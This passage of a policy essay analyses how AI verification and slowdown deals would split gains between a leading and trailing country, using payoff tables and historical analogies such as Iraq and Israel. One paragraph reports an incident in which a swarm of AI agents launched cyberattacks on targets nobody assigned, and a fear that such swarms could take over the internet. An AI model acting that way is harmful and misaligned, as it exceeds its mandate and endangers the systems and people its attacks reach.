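Even if tests showed exactly what a monitoring system detects and leaks, one side might gain much more from using it than the other. In the offer example, a perfect verifier saves 8 on average, and the leader gets all of that because the leader makes the offer.

### How a verifier divides the gains

A verifier can even make the laggard worse off. Suppose the leader puts the chance that the laggard is strong at 0.7 instead of 0.4. The leader then makes the safe offer of 50 even without a verifier, and nobody fights. With a verifier, the leader could identify weak laggards and offer them 20 instead of 50. Since 30% of laggards are weak, this moves 9 on average from the laggard to the leader without preventing any conflict.

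| Chance the laggard is strong | Conflict without a verifier | Leader's gain from a verifier | Laggard's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 20% | 4 | 0 |
| 0.4 | 40% | 8 | 0 |
| 0.7 | 0% | 9 | −9 |
| 0.9 | 0% | 3 | −3 |

A leader's enthusiasm for verification is therefore poor evidence that verification would prevent a conflict. This leader would pay more for a verifier at 0.7 than at 0.4.

When the probability that the laggard is strong is 0.4, verification produces a joint gain that the two sides can share. If the leader gave a strong laggard 60 instead of 50, the leader would average 64 and the laggard 36, each 4 more than without verification. At a probability of 0.7, the leader would have to give back its entire gain of 9 to leave the laggard no worse off on average, and any cost of running the verifier would leave the two sides worse off in total.

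The leader could still tempt strong laggards to prove their strength by offering 55 to any that did and 20 to the rest. It would then average 55.5 instead of 50, while a strong laggard would gain 5 and a weak one would lose 30. A laggard government that doesn't yet know how its AI programme will turn out would expect 44.5 instead of 50, so it should oppose the verifier while it still can.

The split also depends on who makes the offer. Conflict with a strong laggard is worth only 30 to the leader, so a strong laggard that could prove its strength and then make a take-it-or-leave-it offer would demand 70. A country that is ahead in AI may not be able to set the terms, especially if it needs the deal more urgently than its rival.

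### Why a leader might refuse, and why it might accept

American officials mostly talk about the lead that the United States would give up in a slowdown. President Trump answered the September calls for one by saying that the country was ahead of China and that "whoever wins AI, wins" (Castillo and Chan, 2026, *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development*). House Speaker Mike Johnson said that the country would lose its edge under a moratorium (Qi, 2026, *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*). An opinion piece by Leavy (2026) makes the same objection more bluntly in its title, *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*.

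A leader also has more methods worth copying. In September, three American security agencies accused Chinese developers of "aggressive, malicious" efforts to distil American models, or train other models on their answers. China's commerce ministry called the accusation groundless and said that many AI companies use distillation. If rivals can learn from a model's answers, the leader has reason to worry about what they could learn from its training records.

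Suppose the leader in the offer example must also open its own records, and the laggard, whether weak or strong, learns enough from them to raise its chance of winning by 8 percentage points. The leader must then offer every laggard 8 more, which brings the leader's average back down to 60 and transfers its entire gain to the laggard. A leak worth 4 points would split the gain equally, though no leader would choose to share it by leaking information.

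A leader's main reason to accept limits is fear of an accident. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, says he became convinced partly by an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents launched cyberattacks on targets nobody had assigned them. He worries that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm could take over the whole internet. He thinks even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk if developers used it for safety work. An accident in the laggard's laboratory could also harm the leader, so the leader has a reason to want limits on both.

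A leader that fears being overtaken would also benefit from freezing the race while it is still ahead. In January, Amodei described China as the country with "the greatest likelihood of surpassing" the United States, in an essay quoted in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). A leader may also fear sabotage, since a rival that has given up hope of catching up can still try to damage the leader's data centres.

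Amodei wants to slow down without giving up the American lead, so he would keep restricting sales of advanced chips to China. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, he called a full pause "both infeasible and undesirable". AsiaOne reports that in December he described an outcome he considered more realistic than a global pause, in which democracies would constrain China through export controls and better security, while China limited its own development because AI threatens Communist Party rule. A leader that expects this outcome has less reason to make concessions for a deal, because it would get much of the benefit without one.

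### Why a laggard might refuse, and why it might accept

A freeze could leave the laggard permanently in second place. Tong Zhao, an expert on nuclear arms control at the Carnegie Endowment, says in *MAD problem* that Chinese strategists are generally sceptical of agreements with a technologically superior country. He traces this partly to the "unequal treaties" that foreign powers imposed on China in the 19th century. Some in China also suspect that requests for safety data are a trick to obtain Chinese technical secrets.

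China's official response to the September proposals fits this description. Foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would hamper global governance of AI and called for its "open and inclusive development", according to Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only hamper efforts toward sound global AI governance* (2026). The commerce ministry called Amodei's essay further proof that the United States was pursuing "technological hegemony", as Stan (2026) reported in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*. The state-run China Daily published an opinion piece titled *AI needs a steering wheel more than it needs brakes* (2026).

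These statements do not show how China would respond to a slowdown on better terms, because Amodei asked for both cooperation on safety and tighter chip controls in the same essay. Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator quoted by Stan, objected to this combination. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society asked what cooperation on frontier safety would look like if the United States also restricted China's access to the computing power needed for frontier AI.

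By the end of September the tone was warmer. After the two governments agreed to hold talks on AI, Guo called dialogue an "important pathway" and said that relations should rest on "respect, fairness and reciprocity", according to Anadolu Agency's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026). A laggard that expects the leader to take the whole gain can reasonably demand reciprocity.

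A laggard may also want limits, because it may expect to fall further behind if the race continues and is as exposed as the leader to an accident. Leicht and Singer (2026), in *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?*, think that China's position may change as its companies see more evidence of catastrophic risk in their own models. The Union of Concerned Scientists argues that Chinese leaders already seem more worried than American politicians about keeping AI under control, and are open to the idea that sharing what they have learned is in China's interest.

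But the two governments may worry about different dangers. In *AI Safety* (2026), by Lewis, Rostoum and colleagues, the analyst Kevin Allison says that Beijing's overriding concern is to protect the Party. A limit on AI systems that humans cannot control would serve that aim, but a limit on a government's use of AI to watch its citizens might not. Negotiators would need to find a claim that both sides care about verifying.

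### Does China want limits because it is behind?

Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, give the most hostile account of the laggard's motives. They argue that China strongly favours AI arms control partly because it intends to cheat, knowing that American law would bind American companies to a treaty while Party officials would make sure Chinese companies ignored it. China is also behind in foundation models (large general-purpose models on which developers build other products) and the hardware that runs them, so, they say, it would gain by slowing everyone else down while it tried to speed up. They want Washington to deny China and its partners chips, software and expertise, and to develop AI as fast as possible.

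Their second reason relies mostly on their first. If a treaty slowed both countries equally and neither cheated, China would remain behind, unless the treaty set the same ceiling for both. Suppose the leader has 100 units of computing power and the laggard has 10. A ceiling of 100 would stop the leader immediately but let the laggard grow tenfold. A limit on the rate of growth would preserve the leader's advantage. Whether China would gain by being behind therefore depends on how the negotiators write the limit.

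China's behaviour in September is also hard for Dodge and Hochberg to explain. If being behind made a country eager for limits, Beijing should have welcomed the news that the heads of America's leading AI companies wanted to slow down, but it rejected the idea. Tong Zhao explains this better, because he thinks a technological disadvantage makes Chinese officials wary of agreements. Dodge and Hochberg could reply that China wants only the rules it writes itself. They point to its 2025 proposal for a World AI Cooperation Organization, which they see as an attempt to gain access to technology and delay the leader. The proposal does show that China favours some international rules, but a country can want rules on sharing technology without wanting a cap on its own development.

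A deal that benefits one rival can also benefit the other. According to Perry World House's *U.S.-China AI Cooperation Under Trump 2.0*, the United States and the Soviet Union cooperated to prevent accidental nuclear escalation because both would have suffered from it, and the safety of frontier AI is a similar shared interest. Even if China wants limits because it is behind, it could still be offering a deal that the United States should accept.

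Dodge and Hochberg's strongest argument is about cheating. They cite Germany's violations of the Treaty of Versailles, which other governments knew about and did not punish, and the Soviet Union's poor record of complying with arms control. Better verification would not have helped in the German case, because other governments lacked the will to respond. They also consider meaningful verification almost impossible for AI, because the same model can write a legal brief and a phishing campaign. That is a good objection to a ban on particular uses, but a weaker one to a cap on computing power. Their own policy would require the United States to track advanced chips and who rents them, which is much of the information needed to verify such a cap.

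They admit that the current controls leak. Singapore charged three men in 2025 over servers with restricted chips, and Reuters found at least eleven Chinese organisations seeking access to restricted American chips through cloud services. Leaky export controls can still slow a rival, but a treaty that one side evades may restrain only the other. This difference supports their preference for export controls, unless a verifier is likely enough to detect cheating by either side.

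### How large the lead is, and how long it will last

The American lead in AI looks much larger in computing power than in models. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* puts the American advantage in computing power at about tenfold, and estimates that the safety rules under discussion would change the race by perhaps 1–2%. Castillo and Chan write that Chinese models are often cheaper to use than advanced American ones and, by some measures, just as capable.

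These assessments can both be right, because a country with fewer chips can copy methods, learn from a rival's models and use its own chips more efficiently. DeepSeek's R1 model, which shook the American stock market in January 2025, reportedly cost less than $6 million to train. The computing advantage also looks more durable. Dodge and Hochberg cite estimates that the West's control of key inputs, such as chipmaking tools, has a half-life of five to ten years. They disclose that Claude 4.7 largely wrote the section containing these estimates. A tenfold advantage that halved every five years would still be 2.5-fold after ten.

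American policy could change that figure. Chhabra (2025), who works for Anthropic, told a Senate committee that access to advanced chips and chipmaking tools was the most significant controllable factor that could let China close the gap. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University pointed out in September that Anthropic has a commercial interest here, since it competes with Chinese developers.

How the lead will change matters as much to each side as its present size. Suppose the leader is now 6 months ahead in a race for a prize of 100. The race carries a 20% risk of a disaster that leaves both sides with nothing, and a joint slowdown would cut this risk to 10%. If there is no disaster, the leader's chance of winning is 90% with a 12-month lead when the race is decided, 70% with a 6-month lead, and 50% with no lead.

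| Lead if the race continues | Lead if both slow down | Leader's payoff: race, slowdown | Laggard's payoff: race, slowdown | Who prefers the slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 6 months | 56, 63 | 24, 27 | Both |
| 6 months | None | 56, 45 | 24, 45 | Only the laggard |
| None | 6 months | 40, 63 | 40, 27 | Only the leader |
| 12 months | 6 months | 72, 63 | 8, 27 | Only the laggard |
| 6 months | 12 months | 56, 81 | 24, 9 | Only the leader |

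Dodge and Hochberg expect something like the second row, where the laggard catches up during the slowdown. A Chinese official who believes China is about to draw level would see a freeze as an example of the third row. Chinese critics read Amodei's plan as an example of the last row, with a slowdown for everyone and chip controls that widen the American lead.

The fourth row could become more realistic if AI systems do more of the work of building their successors, because a country with more chips could then run more automated researchers. Amodei thinks this process has already begun. If it favours the side with more computing power, the leader will become less willing to slow down while the laggard becomes more willing.

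The two sides can also disagree about the trend. If each expects to gain ground as the race goes on, the leader expects 72 from racing and 63 from a deal that preserves the present gap, while the laggard expects 40 and 27, so both refuse the deal. If each fears that its rival will gain ground, both accept it. Trump's confidence and the Global Times' claim that China is closing the gap suggest that the two countries are closer to the first case, although governments have good reasons to sound confident in public. A verifier could confirm the current size of the gap, but not how it will change.

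A large lead makes the leader less dependent on a deal. A leader two years ahead could slow down alone for a year and remain in front, but one only a few months ahead would need the laggard to slow down too. The laggard gains less from a slowdown the further behind it is. If the lead stayed at 12 months, a slowdown would raise the leader's payoff from 72 to 81 and the laggard's only from 8 to 9. The laggard would therefore refuse an inspection if the secrets it lost would lower its payoff by more than 1.

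### Rival companies

The same conflict of interests exists between companies. Karpf's *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) observes that Amodei's company, Anthropic, was ahead when he called for the race to slow down. Global Times' *GT Economic Investigates* (2026) goes further, concluding that the American executives wanted to protect their dominance of the market. But an insincere motive would not make the proposed limits useless. OpenAI also supported the idea, even though Karpf describes it as losing ground to Anthropic.

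A leading company has much the same reasons to refuse verification as a leading state. Its sales depend on having the best model, and evaluators could learn methods that rivals want to copy. It may accept because an accident at any developer could bring public anger and new regulation on all of them. Amodei also thinks a reputation for safety helps Anthropic recruit, and says the company has sometimes given up revenue or a substantial part of its commercial lead for its mission.

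A trailing company might welcome a slowdown that gave it time to catch up. But it might also run out of money during the slowdown if investors had backed it hoping it would soon overtake the leader. Even without a slowdown, a verifier's report that the company was further behind than investors had thought could hurt it.

Companies have more trouble than states paying each other to join a deal. Leicht and Singer note that almost as much risk remains if even one major developer stays out, which gives a reluctant company a strong bargaining position. But if the leader paid its competitors to develop more slowly, the agreement would look like a cartel and could harm customers in the same way. In a statement quoted by the Center for American Progress, Anthropic asked for a mechanism that was "lawful" as well as verifiable and effective.

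A government can solve this problem for companies in its own country by imposing the same limit on all of them. A trailing company then has to comply whether or not it benefits. No authority can impose a limit on both China and the United States, so a deal between them has to leave both better off.

### Terms that could share the gain

Unequal limits are the most direct way to give the laggard a share of the gain. When the lead stays at 12 months, a slowdown raises the two sides' combined payoff from 80 to 90. Splitting that gain of 10 equally would give the leader 77 and the laggard 13. The treaty could do this by letting the laggard catch up slightly, until the leader's chance of winning fell from 90% to about 86%.

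Suppose the leader has 100 units of computing power and the laggard has 10. A treaty might let the leader grow by 10% a year and the laggard by 50%. After three years they would have about 133 and 34 units, so the leader's advantage would have shrunk from tenfold to about fourfold. A verifier would only have to check each country's growth against a different limit. It would be hard to choose growth rates that keep the leader willing to stay and still give the laggard a reason to join.

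The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 shows both the appeal and the weakness of unequal limits. It allowed Britain and the United States five tons of battleship each for every three of Japan's. Japan had wanted a better ratio, but accepted this one in return for a promise that Britain and the United States would build no new fortifications on most of their islands in the western Pacific. Many Japanese officers resented the ratio as a mark of inferior status, and in 1934 Japan gave notice that it would leave the treaty. Chinese officials who worry about second-tier status might find a ratio just as hard to defend at home, even if it shifted in China's favor over time.

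The leader could instead compensate the laggard with access to the benefits of AI. The safest benefits to share, such as new medicines, would do little to help the laggard break the deal. China has made clear that it objects to the chip controls, so it would probably value access to computing power more, but that access would also give it more capacity for a secret training run. Renting out chips in data centres outside China would be less risky than selling them, because the owner could cut off the service after a breach. Amodei, however, wants Washington to crack down on this kind of remote access.

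Dodge and Hochberg cite the Atoms for Peace programme as a warning. President Eisenhower proposed it in 1953 to share nuclear technology for peaceful purposes, but some of the technology and trained staff ended up in weapons programmes. The laggard keeps what it learns from shared technology after the deal ends, so the leader would do better to offer the use of a system than the knowledge of how to build one.

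Staged reciprocity would limit how much either side has to give before it gets something back. The leader could begin with small concessions. In December, for instance, Anthropic said it would wait 14 days before using new models to help build their successors. If an evaluator confirmed this and Chinese developers adopted a similar rule, the two governments could then trade larger concessions, such as a limit on training runs in return for access to rented chips.

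Paying in stages works well for compliance, which a verifier has to confirm repeatedly. If the leader owes the laggard 10 and pays 1 after each of ten favourable monthly reports, neither side ever has much at risk. A laggard can prove its strength only once, so staged payment suits that less well. Instead, the leader could deposit a bonus in a third country before the verifier reports, with instructions to release it to the laggard if the verifier finds the laggard strong.

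## When staying ambiguous pays better than being verified

A laggard will not prove its strength for a bonus if it expects the proof to provoke an attack. It may prefer deliberate ambiguity, leaving rivals unsure of its capabilities even though it could prove them. The difficulty of proving them often does not explain this choice. Lindsey (2015), in *Military Strategy, Private Information, and War*, notes that soldiers and leaders have historically found many ways to reveal their capabilities credibly and without much cost.

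### Two audiences with opposite fears

Suppose a country faces two possible attackers. A regional rival will attack if it puts the chance that the country is strong below 0.3, because it expects an easy victory. A great power will attack if it puts that chance above 0.6, because it wants to stop a threat from growing. Both now believe the chance is 0.45.

| What the country proves | Chance of strength, as others see it | Regional rival | Great power |
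|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.45 | Holds back | Holds back |
| That it is strong | 1 | Holds back | Attacks |
| That it is weak | 0 | Attacks | Holds back |

Whether strong or weak, the country should turn down even a free and perfectly accurate verifier. Since both types refuse, the refusal gives no information about the country's type, and the estimate stays at 0.45.

Hummel (2015), in *Strategic ambiguity about military capacity with multiple adversaries*, analysed this kind of situation formally. Whether ambiguity can last depends on how hawkish the adversaries are and how accurate their intelligence is. In the example, a spy's report that is right 60% of the time would move the estimate to 0.55 or 0.35, and nobody would attack. A report that is right 70% of the time would move it to 0.66 or 0.26, and in either case one of the two adversaries would attack. Ambiguity stops preventing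 an attack once the report's accuracy exceeds about 65%.

Hawkishness matters because the great power's tolerance for risk may change. If it became willing to attack at 0.4, silence would no longer protect the country, even though nobody had learned anything new.

### Doubt as a substitute for weapons

Baliga and Sjöström (2008), in *Strategic Ambiguity and Arms Proliferation*, found that ambiguity can be good for the big power too. In their model, a small country decides whether to start a secret weapons programme, which may fail. It then decides whether to admit inspectors, who never make mistakes and cost almost nothing. A big power, which may be a dove, a hawk or an opportunist, then decides whether to attack. Doves never want to attack an unarmed country, hawks attack whether or not the country is armed, and opportunists attack only if they think it is probably unarmed.

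An unarmed country refuses inspections because opportunists would attack if they knew it had no weapons. Keeping them unsure is called "deterrence by doubt". An armed country may also refuse, because a big power that saw its weapons might conclude that its leader was the rare kind who would share them with terrorists, and attack. Since both may refuse, a refusal doesn't reveal that a country is unarmed, even when an inspection would provide perfect evidence.

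A simplified version shows how inspections affect the decision to arm. Suppose 30% of big powers are doves, 10% are hawks and 60% are opportunists. An unarmed country loses 100 if attacked, and an armed one loses 50. A weapons programme works half the time. It costs 1 for 40% of small countries and 20 for the rest, and outsiders can't tell which are which. An opportunist gains 10 by attacking an unarmed country, loses 100 by attacking an armed one, and loses 30 if it leaves an armed one alone.

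If inspections are compulsory, an unarmed country has a 70% chance of being attacked and expects to lose 70. An armed country is at risk only from hawks and expects to lose 5. Starting a weapons programme that works half the time therefore reduces a country's expected loss by 32.5, so every country starts one and half end up armed.

Without inspections, only countries that can run a programme cheaply start one, so 20% end up armed. That is enough to deter an opportunist, which would lose 12 on average by attacking and only 6 by holding back. Since only hawks attack, a programme is worth 2.5, and a country for which it would cost 20 doesn't start one.

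The next table varies the cost of the more expensive programmes.

| Cost of a programme for the 60% | Armed without inspections | Armed with inspections | Opportunist's average without inspections | Opportunist's average with inspections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 50% | −15 | −10 |
| 20 | 20% | 50% | −6 | −10 |
| 40 | 20% | 20% | −6 | 2 |

Forced inspections help the opportunist in the top and bottom rows, where they don't change how many countries arm. In the middle row, some countries rely on doubt instead of weapons, and inspections leave even the opportunist worse off. This happens because the big power can't promise to spare a country that turns out to be unarmed, whereas giving up inspections in effect makes that promise.

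Ambiguity still leads to mistakes. An opportunist that would lose only 50 by fighting an armed country would attack despite the doubt. One time in five, it would attack an armed country that it would rather have left alone. Baliga and Sjöström found that such mistakes can make ambiguity bad for the small country even when it helps the big one.

In an extension of the model, the big power can speak first. Some opportunists then make tough demands for inspections, and the small country responds by arming. Doves and hawks make conciliatory statements, because they have already decided what to do and only want the small country to stay unarmed. If hawks are too common compared with doves, the small country stops believing these statements.

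Monteiro's *When Do Power Shifts Lead to War?* summarises work with Alexandre Debs that supports the opposite conclusion. If rivals can see a state's decision to invest in a large shift of power, they will attack to prevent it. The state expects this and doesn't invest, so full transparency keeps the peace. The two models differ in what outsiders can see. In Baliga and Sjöström's model, inspectors report only whether the country has weapons, while in Debs and Monteiro's, rivals see the decision to build them. If the same holds for AI, checks on training runs in progress would discourage a secret build-up, while tests that only measured finished models could encourage one.

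### Why states create uncertainty

The parties to a failed negotiation may have created the private information that caused the failure. In *Strategic Uncertainty as a Cause of War*, Meirowitz and Sartori (2008) modeled two states that start with no secrets and can each invest in their military before bargaining. They found that each state has an incentive to keep the other guessing about its exact strength, even though this creates a risk of war.

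In the offer example, suppose the laggard starts out weak and can secretly become strong for 15. If the leader were sure the laggard would do this, it would offer 50, and the laggard could take the 50 without spending the 15. If the leader were sure the laggard would stay weak, it would offer 20, and the laggard would do better to become strong and fight, ending up with 35. The only stable outcome is for both to be unpredictable. The laggard becomes strong 60% of the time, the leader offers 50 half the time and 20 otherwise, and conflict occurs 30% of the time.

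A verifier that revealed the build-up would prevent all this conflict. But the laggard would then always become strong, since this would earn it 35 instead of 20. On average, the leader would get 50 and the laggard 35, the same as without the verifier. The extra arming would use up everything saved on conflict, so neither side would have a reason to ask for verification.

### Iraq's missing weapons

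Iraq used chemical weapons extensively in its war with Iran from 1980 to 1988, and by January 1991 it was within a few years of producing a nuclear weapon. After Iraq's defeat in the 1991 Gulf War, the United Nations made its oil exports conditional on disarmament. The CIA's *Regime Strategic Intent* (2004), written by the team that searched the country after the 2003 invasion, concluded that Iraq's capability was essentially gone after 1991. Biological weapons were a partial exception, since Iraq hid that programme until 1995 and destroyed the last facilities in 1996. Saddam Hussein meant to rebuild once sanctions ended.

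Saddam wanted above all to deter Iran. He believed chemical weapons had stopped Iranian offensives and fear of his arsenal had kept the American-led coalition from going further in 1991. So while Iraq told the United Nations that it had disarmed, he wanted Iran to doubt it. Baliga and Sjöström cite an account of Saddam telling his inner circle that Iraq had no such weapons. When someone suggested removing all doubt, Saddam refused because he thought it would encourage his enemies to attack.

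Saddam Hussein gave a similar explanation in FBI interviews after his capture, which the National Security Archive (2009) obtained and published. The agent's notes record that the threat from Iran was "the major factor" in Saddam's refusal to let inspectors return, according to The Irish Times' *Saddam saw Iran as main enemy, records suggest*. He also feared that the inspectors "would have directly identified to the Iranians where to inflict maximum damage" (quoted in History News Network's *Documents Show Iraqi Dictator's Fears*).

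Coe and Vaynman think that investigators overstated Iran's role, and that Saddam mainly feared that the inspectors were spying for the United States, which was trying to overthrow him. The CIA infiltrated the inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with coup plotters. Saddam's palaces were large enough to hide weapons work, but he also lived in them. The Special Security Office was responsible for both concealing the weapons programmes and protecting Saddam. Almost all the inspections that Iraq obstructed involved sites like the palaces and the Office's facilities.

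Coe and Vaynman can point to recordings in which Saddam and his officials discuss the danger inspections posed to the regime. The recordings are better evidence than statements by prisoners, some of whom expected to stand trial. The CIA's report itself says that Saddam never discussed deception as a policy. But he could have feared both Iran's military and American spies.

An AI verifier could have dealt with only one of these fears. If it had reported that Iraq had no banned weapons and erased everything else, American spies would have learned nothing about Saddam's bodyguards. But he wanted to keep that finding from Iran. Giving it to Washington in confidence would not have helped for long, because Iran could have guessed it when the sanctions ended.

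Iraq had also made its own disarmament hard to prove. According to War on the Rocks' *The Icarus Trap*, Saddam ordered the destruction of the weapons in 1991 without keeping records that could have convinced inspectors. When Iraq admitted more about its past programmes in 1995, inspectors and American leaders grew more convinced that it was hiding something else. Braut-Hegghammer's *Cheater's Dilemma* (2020) explains that both further admissions and continued denials kept the sanctions in place. Saddam ordered full cooperation in August 1995, but his officials kept acting as if they had something to hide, according to the Belfer Center's *Cheater's Dilemma*.

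Coe and Vaynman write that by 2002 American intelligence agencies had almost no direct evidence of continuing weapons programmes. The agencies assumed that the programmes existed, and because Iraq was known to be skilled at concealment, the lack of evidence did little to change their minds. Saddam didn't grasp how much American attitudes had changed after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and thought an invasion very unlikely. In the terms of the two-audience example, he had not noticed that the great power had lowered its threshold. Inspectors returned in late 2002, but the United States invaded the following March. The Spokesman-Review reported that Saddam later acknowledged he should have let the United Nations watch the weapons being destroyed.

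Earlier proof that Iraq had no weapons of mass destruction might not have saved Saddam Hussein. *Why Did the United States Invade Iraq?* (2023) describes a continuing dispute between scholars who think the Bush administration mainly feared Iraq's weapons and links to terrorists, and others who think it mainly wanted to extend American dominance. If the second group is right, verification would have removed a justification for the war without removing its main cause.

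### Why Israel's ambiguity has lasted

Israel has declined for decades to confirm or deny that it has nuclear weapons. Baliga and Sjöström quote a journalist's suggestion that this gives it a deterrent without an open declaration, which might bring sanctions or encourage a regional arms race.

Several differences between Israel and Iraq help explain why Israel's policy has survived. Most governments believe that Israel has the weapons, so its deterrent doesn't depend on a bluff that a rival could expose. Israel mainly withholds an admission, which lets other governments avoid a response they might otherwise feel obliged to make. It never signed the treaty that would have required it to open all its nuclear sites to inspectors, so staying silent doesn't violate it. The United States, the country best able to punish Israel, is also its ally.

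Israel's silence about its arsenal has not reassured everyone. According to the CIA's report, Saddam knew about the arsenal and wanted weapons partly to balance it, although he was more concerned about Iran.

### Ambiguity about AI

A developer that has a powerful unreleased model, and that everyone assumes has one, is in a position like Israel's. A laggard that hints at a breakthrough it has not made is closer to Iraq. A single rival can also be both audiences in the two-audience example. A leader might offer a laggard worse terms if verification showed it was weak, and sabotage it if verification showed it was about to take the lead.

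A developer with a strong internal model must decide how much to reveal. *Conceal or Reveal?*, a study of secret military capabilities, observes that a capability can't impress rivals who don't know about it, but once they do, they may find ways to counter it. Its case study of Cold War anti-submarine warfare suggests that the choice depends on how unique the capability is and how the rival is likely to respond. A list of unpatched security flaws loses its value once a rival sees it, but a model's ability to find new flaws does not. The December announcement about cryptographic weaknesses showed rivals something about the power of unreleased models, but not how to match it.

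Vague claims of a breakthrough are easy to make, and a sensible rival will discount them. They can still deter, because the rival only has to think the claim likely enough to make an attack or an ultimatum look risky. Silence about military use works similarly, because outsiders cannot easily tell military AI from civilian AI.

Ambiguity can also invite the attack it is meant to prevent. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Karl Mueller groups the ways to avert an attack on AI facilities into three types: making it likely to fail, threatening retaliation, and reassuring the rival. Hiding a data centre makes it harder to attack, but a rival that can't see what is going on inside is harder to reassure.

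The comparison with Iraq is weakest where secrets are hard to keep. Iraq punished disloyalty with death, yet outsiders learned much of what it had concealed after Saddam's son-in-law defected in 1995. AI researchers can resign and join a competitor. They can much more easily reveal a secret model than prove that none exists, so the absence of leaks is evidence of weakness. Suppose a strong developer has a 50% chance of a leak within a year, while a weak one has nothing to leak. Rivals who initially put the chance that a developer is strong at 0.45 would lower it to 0.29 after a year without leaks. That is just under the 0.3 threshold below which the regional rival attacks, so a weak developer can't rely on silence to deter an attack for long.

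Companies also have to release models to earn money, and any customer, including a rival, can test them. Each release shows a minimum level of capability, which leaves doubt mainly about what the developer has built since. Military systems and government laboratories have no such customers, so ambiguity about them could last for years.

The United States and China also need this protection less than Iraq did. Their nuclear weapons already deter an invasion, so doubt about their AI mostly affects the terms of a deal and the risk of sabotage. A smaller country without nuclear weapons might lose more by proving that its AI is weak.

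### When verification becomes the better choice

A rival that can't tell whether a laggard's breakthrough is real may prepare for the worst. Suppose a counter-build-up lowers the rival's payoff by 10, and being unprepared for a strong laggard would lower it by 40. The rival will build up whenever it thinks the chance that the laggard is strong is above 25%. If it puts that chance at 45%, a weak laggard that keeps quiet faces the same build-up as a strong one. A weak laggard that wants to slow the race more than it wants to look dangerous would do better to prove that it is weak.

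Proof also becomes attractive when silence no longer prevents an attack. In the earlier example of a country with two possible attackers, suppose the country would lose 60 if the great power attacked and 20 if the regional rival did. If the great power becomes willing to attack at 0.4, a weak country that stays silent loses 60, while one that proves its weakness loses only 20. A strong country gains nothing by proving its strength, since the great power will attack either way.

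A guarantee of protection could remove the remaining loss of 20. Saddam told the FBI that if the United Nations had lifted its sanctions, Iraq would have sought a security agreement with the United States against Iran. But that agreement would have protected him only after he had shown that he was disarmed. He would have needed the guarantee first for it to be safe to show this. A laggard in AI would likewise want a binding promise before disclosing anything.

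A country may not need a guarantee if the verifier answers a narrower question. Suppose the verifier reports only whether the country has stayed under a limit on training runs, and that 90% of weak countries and 70% of strong ones could pass. After a pass, the estimated chance that the country is strong would fall from 0.45 to 0.39, which is still between the two thresholds. The country could prove its compliance while remaining ambiguous about its strength. This would not work with a limit that almost no strong country could meet, because passing would nearly reveal that the country is weak.

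A developer that prefers ambiguity today may need to prove its past conduct later. Iraq faced this problem after it had destroyed its weapons without keeping records. To be able to provide proof later, the developer can have its chips produce signed records of their use from the start, and it can keep those records under seal. It would not have to show them to anyone until staying silent became more dangerous than disclosing them.

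## Whether a verified deal would be kept

Sealed records can show that a developer has kept its promises so far, but they can't stop it from breaking them later, when it may be much stronger. A rival that expects the developer to break its promises may refuse a deal, or attack while it still can, even if neither side is hiding anything.

### When power shifts faster than the leader can pay for it

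Powell, whose 2006 article questioned informational explanations of long wars, also worked out when this happens. In his model, two sides divide a benefit in every period, and each knows everything about the other. Suppose the benefit is worth 1 per period and both sides value next period's benefit at 0.9 times this period's, so the whole stream is worth 10. A conflict today would be worth 5 to the leader and 3 to the laggard. Conflict would destroy the other 2, so both could do better with a deal. But next period the leader will complete a breakthrough that lets it take everything without any loss to itself. Conflict will then be worth 10 to the leader and 0 to the laggard.

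The leader has to offer the laggard at least 3 to keep the peace today. It can hand over all of this period's benefit, which is worth 1, and promise a share of later benefits, but after the breakthrough nobody could make it keep that promise. The laggard therefore values the whole offer at 1 and starts a conflict. The leader ends up with 5. It would have preferred to give the laggard 3 and keep 7, but it had no way to commit to that.

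In general, the laggard will fight if

*L* > 1 + δ(*B* − *F*).

*L* is what conflict is worth to the laggard now, δ is 0.9 in the example, *B* is the whole stream of benefits, and *F* is what conflict will be worth to the leader next period. The leader can credibly promise to leave at most *B* − *F*, the part of the stream it could not win by fighting. In Powell's other statement of the condition, bargaining fails when one side's gain in power over a single period exceeds what a deal would save. In the example, the gain is 4 (0.9 × 10 minus 5) and a deal would save 2.

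If the shift is smaller, the leader may be able to keep the peace by making concessions. Suppose that after the shift the leader gives the laggard exactly what conflict would then be worth to it.

| Laggard's conflict value next period | What the leader must give this period | Does a deal hold? |
|---|---|---|
| 3 (no shift) | 0.30 | Yes |
| 2.5 | 0.75 | Yes |
| 2.22 | 1.00 | Only just |
| 1 | 2.10 | No |
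| 0 | 3.00 | No |

The leader has only 1 to give, so a deal holds if the laggard's conflict value falls no lower than 2.22. The limit is slightly looser if conflict would still hurt the leader after the shift, because the leader could then credibly leave the laggard something extra to avoid conflict.

An AI verifier can help by confirming that the leader is obeying a limit that slows the shift. Confirming that the breakthrough is coming wouldn't help, since both sides already know that. The laggard has no reason to believe an unchecked promise to slow down, but a verified limit that kept the laggard's conflict value at 2.5 would let the leader make an acceptable offer.

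### Power that the deal does not forbid

This differs from Coe and Vaynman's finding that two sides can always make a deal if monitoring is perfect and reveals nothing militarily useful, because in their model a state gains power only by arming, which the deal forbids. In Powell's example, power shifts whatever the two sides agree to.

Debs and Monteiro (2014) also separate these causes in *Known Unknowns*. They argue that large, rapid shifts in power rarely come from economic growth. Most come from military investments, which a state can decide not to make. Fear of attack deters a state from making investments that its rivals can see. But if a state can hide an investment, it may be tempted to finish the weapon before its rivals find out, and rivals who expect this may attack without conclusive evidence.

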